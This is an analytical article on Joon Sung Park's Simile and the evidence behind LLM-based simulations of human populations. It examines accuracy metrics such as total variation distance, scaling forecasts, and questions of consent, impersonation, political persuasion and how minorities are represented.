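Training helped much more when the model had already seen part of the same study. On new versions of a familiar experiment, the distribution error of a second model, LLaMA3-8B, fell from 0.219 to 0.063. A company with years of its own test results might therefore gain more than one that enters a new market. But the results provide little evidence about the say-do gap, since the outcomes are answers to questions, such as how worried someone is about the economy, rather than actual purchases.

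In November 2026, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provided stronger evidence for specialized training. It presented Chiron, an open model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Across 29 kinds of behavior, Chiron predicted 50.4 percent of individual responses correctly, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for three frontier models that included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The difference was larger for the effects of experiments, which Chiron misjudged by 0.22 standard deviations on average and the best frontier model by 1.25. Many effects in social science are smaller than half a standard deviation, so a prediction that is off by 1.25 is useless for choosing between two messages.

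These results support Park's view that models of people need their own training. They don't show that the training needs Simile's interviews or its customers' data, because Chiron used neither. Park also said that Simile sees early signs of a scaling law, with predictable gains from more human data and computing power, but he gave Latent Space no curve or numbers. One reason for caution is that when Ziems and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on psychology experiments, the larger models still had no reliable advantage on four of the five tasks that had scaled worst.

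### What a TVD below 0.15 permits

To judge a simulated group, Simile uses total variation distance (TVD), the measure on which SimBench also bases its score. It compares the share of people who chose each answer (p) with the share of agents who did (q):

TVD = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A TVD of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. Park told Sequoia Capital that a value below about 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions". Two invented examples show what that threshold allows:

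| People's answers (%) | Agents' answers (%) | TVD | TVD if all answers are assumed equally popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 52 / 48 | 45 / 55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In the first example, the differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, so the TVD is half their sum, 10 points or 0.10. The agents rank the answers correctly, so a company that picked the most popular option would choose well. The second simulation has a lower TVD and passes more easily, but it reverses the majority. It is also less accurate than assuming an even split, which requires no information about the people being simulated.

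A simulation can reverse the order of two answers once its TVD exceeds half the gap between them, so one that passes at 0.15 could reverse a lead of almost 30 points. For example, if people answered 50/30/20 and agents answered 36/44/20, the TVD would be 0.14. The threshold is also easy to meet on an evenly split yes-or-no question, where asking eight randomly chosen people gives an average TVD of about 0.14.

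Park compares Simile's work on such standards to the way scientists settled on p < 0.05. Under that convention, when there is no real effect, a test will wrongly report one at most 5 percent of the time. By contrast, a TVD of 0.15 has no fixed error rate for decisions, because the risk depends on how close the options are. Customers also can't calculate the TVD for a new question until real people have answered it, so they have to rely on Simile's record with similar questions.

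### When errors build up

Errors can also accumulate in a simulated society, because each agent reacts to what other agents have done. If 20 steps in a chain all have to go right and each is 95 percent reliable, the whole chain succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Park whether errors accumulate this way, and he said it depends on the question.

Park said that some simulations converge, reaching a similar result despite small errors along the way. His example was a network of people or web pages, where a few members end up with far more links than the rest. Others diverge, so a small early change can alter the outcome, as in an election or the events before World War I. He would run these simulations perhaps 100 times each, count how often each outcome occurs and use the spread to calculate confidence.

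The distinction is useful, but convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A simulation may reliably predict that hubs will form but not who will become one, which is what a company usually wants to know. Agents that all share a bias, as Smallville's agreeable characters did, can also converge on the wrong answer. Park told Sequoia Capital that nobody yet has a robust mathematical account of which simulations converge.

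Repeated runs have a more basic limit. Suppose that a candidate's real chance of winning is 40 percent, but the simulated voters are too easily persuaded and the candidate wins 90 percent of simulated elections. After 1,000 runs, the calculated 95 percent interval would be about 88 to 92 percent. More runs would narrow it further around 90 and bring it no closer to 40. In symbols, for an estimate averaged over n runs:

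expected squared error = bias² + variance between runs ÷ n

Running a simulation more times reduces the random variation in its average forecast, but not the bias. Estimating the bias requires comparing many simulated forecasts with what later happened, which is difficult for elections or wars because there are few of them.

Simile already sells one simulation with interacting agents, a rehearsal for earnings calls, where financial analysts question executives about company results. Its best-known accuracy claim, that it predicts eight of every ten questions on average, comes from an interview Park gave to the technology show TBPN on February 12, 2026. TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), a third-party summary, reports the claim without the number of calls tested or a rule for what counts as a match. Simile does not appear to have published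 an evaluation. The figure is hard to interpret without one, because analysts routinely ask about sales forecasts and profit margins, and a long enough list of guesses would cover most calls. A convincing test would fix the number of guesses before each call and compare them with the previous quarter's questions.

### Predicting the future and shaping it

Park says most of his customers don't want a forecast. He told Latent Space that warning a company its sales will collapse in two quarters doesn't help much, because managers want to know what to do now to prevent it. Ideally, a user would give the simulation a goal and get back the steps to reach it, including unexpected ones. He gave the example of a carmaker that advertises its electric vehicles so well that buyers lose interest in its other cars and total sales fall.

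This explains why he values RCTs so highly, but a simulation still has to predict what would happen under each action, including the one nobody takes, to recommend one over another. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs overestimated the effects of experiments by a factor of two to ten and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32 percent of the time. A model with those faults could forecast next quarter's sales well and still give bad advice about how to raise them.

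Park's example of what simulation could achieve is the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Around 1970, Schelling placed counters of two colors on a grid and applied one rule: a counter moves if too few of its neighbors share its color. Suppose the minimum is a third. When a blue counter leaves a mostly red area, the blue counters next to it lose a matching neighbor, and some may fall below a third and move too. The grid can end up sharply segregated even though the rule allows every counter to stay in a mixed neighborhood.

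Park draws the lesson from Schelling's model that mild preferences can produce what looks like the work of strong prejudice. He hopes generative agents will offer similar lessons on harder questions, since colored dots are a poor description of people. But Schelling's model persuaded people partly because it was simple enough for anyone to follow the moves and see why the colors separate. It also showed only that mild preferences could segregate a city, not that they had done so in any real one. With thousands of LLM-based agents, it is harder both to explain an outcome and to show that the explanation holds in a real society, because the cause may lie in the language model's training rather than in anything the agents did. Park also told Latent Space that Schelling won the Nobel Prize for laying the groundwork for simulation, but the 2005 prize honored his use of game theory to explain conflict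 and cooperation.

### From a million agents to 8 billion

Park's forecasts have become much larger since 2023:

| Date | Forecast | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Serious commercial attempts in two to three years | Simile announced its first $100 million in February 2026 |
| April 2023 | A society of perhaps a million agents within 30 years | CVS was using 400,000 twins by autumn 2025, though not necessarily as one interacting society |
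| 2023 | A simulation like Westworld may be easier to build than an agent that orders pizza | Agents that make purchases were on sale by late 2026 |
| June 2026 | Single simulations that cost $100 million and run for months | Park gave no date |
| August 2026 | A simulation of 8 billion people, imagined 5 or 10 years ahead | The period runs from 2031 to 2036 |

The commercial forecast he gave to PC Gamer was accurate. The pizza remark is more revealing because it rests on a distinction between hard-edged problems, where an agent must get a particular result right, and soft-edged ones, where many results are acceptable. A pizza order has to arrive at the right address with the right toppings, whereas the lifelike robots in the television series Westworld only have to convince the visitors to their theme park.

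By December 2026, subscribers paying $20 a month could use OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Park had told Latent Space in August that he had not yet seen a true personal assistant. He again used pizza as his example, saying that an agent that orders him a Hawaiian has failed because he dislikes pineapple on pizza. By that standard, knowing the customer is harder than completing the purchase, so Dots doesn't refute him. But his own distinction between soft-edged and hard-edged tasks now weakens the original comparison. Smallville was soft-edged because it only had to be believable. A simulation that predicts patients' behavior for CVS is hard-edged, and no one has shown that this is easier than ordering a meal for someone.

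The number of simulated people is a poor measure of progress toward simulating the world's 8 billion people. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes a project called MatrAIx that has already created 8.3 billion AI personas. Park told Latent Space that a similar billion-persona project fell short because combining professions, backgrounds and personality types only retrieves what a model already assumes about such people. He said that simulation would be solved if that were enough.

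Real data will be harder to scale. Park said Simile collects data on tens of thousands of people a week and can reach tens of millions through its partners. At 50,000 a week, interviewing 8 billion people would take about 3,000 years. A simulated world would therefore consist mostly of people inferred from others, and the inference would be weakest where data are scarce. In the tests by Ziems and colleagues, the lowest error of any model on survey answers was about twice as high for Myanmar as for India. Money would also be tight. Park hasn't said a $100 million run would cover the whole world, but if it did, the budget would be 1.25 cents per person.

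He would spend such sums on questions that no experiment can answer, such as how countries might cooperate on climate change, when bank runs start and which signs precede the collapse of a democracy. Notes for an August interview, 20VC's *Simile CEO* (2026), go further and list "Why Stock Markets May Not Exist in 5 Years Time" among the topics. Most of these questions seem to be of Park's diverging kind, and they unfold over years. Ziems and colleagues found that predictions of changes in people's lives improved especially slowly. Their best model got 65 percent of answers right in the latest wave of a long-running American survey, and they estimate that five more points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. Park compared today's simulations to chatbots at the stage of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already useful but still had much room to improve.

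## 2023 to 2026: Park's answers on misuse and effects on society

Interviewers have asked Park about misuse since the month Smallville appeared. At first they worried about toxic models and people growing attached to fictional characters. After his team simulated real people, the main concern became impersonation. Since Simile began selling simulations, Park has also had to explain how it obtains consent and whether it will work in politics.

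### 2023: toxic agents and science fiction

PC Gamer asked Park whether developers might train agents on soap opera dialogue or other text with more conflict. He thought they would be able to, since smaller groups were already replicating OpenAI's large models "to a surprising degree". He left open whether they should. He said the benefit of a model that can produce toxic content for a simulation may outweigh the harm in some cases and not in others, and that no single researcher should decide.

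His own work shows what the benefit could be. The simulated subreddits of 2022 included trolls so that designers could find weaknesses in their rules before opening a forum. If the agents never insulted anyone, every forum would look safe. Park told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that without simulations, designers have to test on real users, who suffer if a social media feed spreads negative emotions. But a model that can fill a test forum with convincing abuse can do the same to a real one. Park left the decision to "society" and did not say who would make it.

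The question is more pressing now that Simile is building models meant to repeat people's mistakes and biases. A faithful model of a prejudiced person would have to give prejudiced answers. Park doesn't appear to have said since 2023 what limits he would put on such a model.

The Smallville paper has its own section on ethics, which covers four risks:

| Risk | Example | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
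| Attachment | A user becomes emotionally dependent on an agent | Agents disclose that they are software and don't, for instance, return declarations of love |
| Errors | A smart home misjudges what its owner wants | Developers follow established design practice; the team itself kept to a game, where mistakes do little harm |
| Deception | Deepfakes, misinformation and persuasion tailored to its target | Platforms log what goes into and comes out of each agent |
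| Over-reliance | Designers consult agents instead of people | Designers use agents for early prototypes and for tests that would be difficult or risky with people |

Park told PC Gamer that the team had turned partly to science fiction because academics had not yet discussed the concerns that first came to mind. Academics had discussed attachment more than the other concerns, and the paper cites a 1996 book on how people treat computers and television like real people.

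Two of the safeguards have weaknesses. Disclosure prevents deception, but the team wrote that users may become attached to an agent even when they know it is software. Logging works only if whoever runs the agent keeps a log, and someone with a private copy of a model has no reason to. The team acknowledged that logging can't prevent misuse, but hoped that it would deter people, and that the year or so it had taken to build the architecture would too. The development time didn't remain an obstacle for long, because when Park and colleagues spoke at a16z in November 2023, seven months after the paper appeared, the firm was already directing its audience to AI Town, another virtual town with AI residents.

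### 2024 and 2025: who owns a copy of a person?

Each agent in the study of 1,052 people represented a real person, whom a misused copy could embarrass or defraud. Biometric Update's *AI model that copies human personality opens questions on deepfakes*, published that November, raised the question of whether scammers who already fake voices and faces might fake personalities next. It quotes Park looking forward to "small 'yous' running around" and making the decisions their originals would have made. Such agents would carry greater risks than digital twins that only answer surveys, because they could spend a person's money as well as misstate their opinions.

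Park accepted that such worries were reasonable. He told Stanford HAI that a generative agent is a new kind of self-portrait and, like genomic data, should belong to the person it portrays and stay under that person's control.

The comparison with genomic data fits better than the one with a self-portrait. A self-portrait belongs to its subject because the subject painted it, but here the participants supplied the material and the researchers' software built the agents. Park didn't mention that a life story, like a genome, also reveals things about a person's relatives. A participant who describes a brother's addiction puts information about the brother into the agent, although he never agreed to take part.

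The team backed the principle with three safeguards:

- The agents are not open to the public. Researchers have to apply for access and give strict assurances about privacy.
- An audit log records every use of every agent, so participants can see what theirs has been doing.
- Participants can withdraw their consent. Park said a person should be able to remove their agent "from all contexts where it is functioning".

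These are stronger than the log proposed in 2023, which was meant to help platforms catch abusers. The new log also gives the person portrayed a way to object. In a policy brief, also from Stanford HAI, the team added that the agents hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals, so researchers and policymakers need to agree on monitoring and consent.

But the safeguards cover only the agents the team built, so they can't stop someone from making a twin out of a person's emails, posts or podcast appearances. Scientific American reported that people have given ChatGPT the messages of dead relatives, who can't consent, check a log or withdraw, and received convincing imitations.

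An impersonator also doesn't need the accuracy that Park's team worked for. A scammer has to convince one victim for a few minutes, which is closer to Smallville's standard of believability. A two-hour interview may be the wrong material for that. The Scientific American reporter found that his agent, built from such an interview, didn't speak like him. A few years of his text messages would probably have worked better. Restricting access therefore protects what participants told the interviewer, which is worth protecting, but does little to prevent impersonation in general.

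Park concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks because simulation could help with problems that societies are failing to solve, such as climate change and pandemics. He may be right, but those benefits require agents that can predict how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. The evidence for that in 2024 was that agents had replicated four of five experiments. Impersonation is a risk even if agents cannot make such predictions, because they only need to sound plausible.

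### 2026: from study participants to a product

Park told Latent Space that Simile cares "a lot about the consent process". He said the people it recruits know that they are joining a community in which they share data and have themselves represented. This is a clear answer for the people Simile interviews, but Simile also has other sources of data.

The jobs site Simplify reprints an October 2026 Business Insider report in its company profile *Simile*. In the report, Park said that partners such as Gallup, whose members have agreed to participate, give Simile data from more than 40 million people. He said Simile also trains its models on transaction and mobility data, which record what people buy and where they go. It isn't clear from the report whether those people agreed to this use. Park had also mentioned web scraping to Latent Space as a possible source of behavioral data, and scraping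 normally involves no consent.

Companies' customer records raise the same problem. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies soon ask how to use the data they already hold, and gave the example of CVS and its "90 million customers, let's say". Someone who gives a pharmacy their details to fill a prescription has not obviously agreed to become part of a simulation. Park wants to use such data "in a responsible and ethical way" but didn't explain what that would require. The phrase could describe a strict policy of asking each customer first or a loose one of relying on a clause in the store's terms.

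He has also not said whether ownership, the audit log and the right to withdraw carried over from the study to the product. In February 2026, neither Simile's home page nor its launch announcement, *The Simulation Company*, mentioned any of them. Companies usually put such terms in their privacy notices, and Simplify reports that Simile updated its notices on September 24 and October 28. Simplify lists the updates as a risk that could attract regulators but doesn't describe what changed, so the changes could equally have strengthened people's rights.

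There are practical reasons why the safeguards might be harder to keep in a business:

- **Withdrawal.** In the original study, deleting a participant's transcript and notes deleted the agent. Simile also trains its own models on people's data. Deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and retraining without one person is expensive.
- **The audit log.** A participant who could read every question put to their agent would see customers' unreleased products and advertisements. Customers pay partly to keep those secret.
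- **Consent.** Park confirmed to Latent Space that Simile can reuse a person's data in all later studies. Someone who signs up can't know which companies will question their agent or what about, and without a log they won't find out.

The safeguards are still possible. For example, Simile could show people which topics their agents have answered questions on while keeping customers' names confidential.

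### Politics

Park told Latent Space that Simile had "not worked deeply with politics". He said there was certainly demand, but that companies have to be particularly thoughtful in this area. Simile wanted guardrails in place before serving that demand. Two months earlier, when speaking to Sequoia Capital, he had used an election as an example but added that Simile was not necessarily going into that now. He was more enthusiastic about simulating policies. When the interviewer suggested that politicians could run a simulation instead of arguing about a policy's effects, Park agreed and said it could cover the next five to ten years.

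A political campaign would pay mostly to learn how to win support for a policy, rather than to predict the policy's effects. Simile already does this kind of work for companies when it compares product messages. Park told Sequoia Capital that customers who now test five to ten ideas soon imagine testing 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subpopulations. For campaign messages, that would mean a million tests of which argument works on whom. His team listed this kind of tailored persuasion as a risk in 2023. Simile would need little new technology to offer it, so whether it does depends almost entirely on company policy.

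Park has not described the guardrails. To be effective, they would have to restrict what customers can ask as well as who can be a customer. A rule that barred only political campaigns would still let a trade association test arguments against a new regulation. Simile's launch announcement says that companies already use the product to "test policy changes", which could mean public policy or a store's returns policy. Business Insider reported Park as saying that users can ask the simulated people anything.

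### Do agents give people a voice?

Park's most ambitious social claim is that simulation can ensure people's voices "are always represented in rooms where the decisions" about them are made. He told Latent Space that organizations like to say they have listened to their users but rarely do, because asking is slow and expensive and nobody will answer 1,000 survey questions for one company, whereas agents will.

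Just before this, he had said that where companies have used human panels, "we can now replace" them with agents. He immediately added that this was not replacing human panels, because Simile's simulations are grounded in real people. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that companies still need people to supply the data but no longer need them to answer each new question. That is still a large change for panel members, who describe themselves once and from then on have software answer for them.

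It is also a change from 2023, when Park's team wrote that agents should never be a substitute for real human input in studies and design. Gallup, Simile's partner, still uses similar language and hopes that AI methods will "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people. Gallup is independently validating Simile's method, and the early results are encouraging but don't justify replacing human respondents. It found simulated answers for the general population close enough to real ones to justify "continued exploration", particularly on topics the original interviews had covered.

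Park has a good reply to critics who say that AI makes up its respondents. Nelson (2024), in *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?*, described how the polling firm Harris Poll tried to do market research with an LLM without collecting any data, and concluded that it couldn't produce meaningful insights that way. Park agrees that real data are necessary, and supplying them is most of Simile's business.

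Whether people gain or lose a voice depends largely on what the agents replace. Even a rough simulation of customers' views is probably better than a manager's guess, but if it replaces asking 500 customers, they lose the chance to say something the model didn't predict. In a testimonial on Simile's home page, Wealthfront's head of user research says that Simile expanded the scope of Wealthfront's qualitative research 15 times, and that talking to simulated customers helps identify subjects for further research. There, the agents seem to add to research more than replace it, although Simile chose the quotation.

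Even an accurate agent has fewer ways to object than a person does. A patient can tell a pharmacy that it is asking about the wrong problem, complain to a newspaper if nothing changes, or take their prescriptions elsewhere. An agent can object only when someone prompts it, and the person it represents may never find out. It may also invent things, as the Scientific American reporter's agent did. The study's audit log would help, because people could check and correct what their agents had said.

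### Minorities and the average

Simile advertises access to "niche populations" and "hard to engage groups" on its home page. Representation would matter most for these people, but a model is also most likely to get them wrong. Park's team warned in 2023 that agents might struggle to portray marginalized groups because data about them is scarce. The Columbia mega-study later found that its digital twins relied on stereotypes.

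Park told Stanford HAI that interviews help because they capture people's idiosyncrasies. In his study, interviews slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between racial groups, but that gap reflects only how often the agents were wrong about each group. If agents got 30 of every 100 answers wrong for each of two groups, the gap would be zero, even if the mistakes about one group were scattered and those about the other all followed a stereotype.

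Simile's main measure, total variation distance (TVD), can also hide the problem. Suppose a minority makes up 12 percent of a population and 80 percent of its members oppose a plan, but only 20 percent of their agents do. If the agents are exactly right about everyone else, the TVD for the whole population is 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.07. That easily meets Park's threshold of 0.15, even though the simulation has reversed the minority's view. Simile would have to calculate the TVD separately for each group to detect the error.

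Small sample sizes are another problem. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population would have about 21 members in a sample of 1,052. Even if their agents were perfect copies, an estimate of the group's opinion could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. Asking the agents more questions doesn't help, because they are still based on only 21 people. Simile recruits extra people from a group when a customer asks about it, which is the right remedy but doesn't help groups that no customer asks about.

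Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University who studies how AI affects creativity, told Scientific American that even the most advanced algorithm reverts to the average of its training data. As people come to rely on a few such systems, he expects "homogenization", with individual quirks dismissed as outliers. Green was talking about predictive AI in general, and the article doesn't include a reply from Park.

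Park came closest to answering a year later, when he told Sequoia Capital that today's frontier models are like a CPU, a single processor that is very good at hard problems. He wants Simile's model to be more like a GPU, a chip with many small units, each of which would represent a different part of the population. This addresses the first half of Green's objection, and some evidence supports it, since training on experiments has helped models reproduce how much people differ.

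It doesn't address what companies do with the results. Suppose ten snack makers consult the same accurate simulation and learn that 60 percent of people prefer a mild flavor to a spicy one. If they all launch the mild one, the other 40 percent find nothing they like on the shelf. A company that asked specifically about people who like spicy food would see a large market that its competitors had missed.
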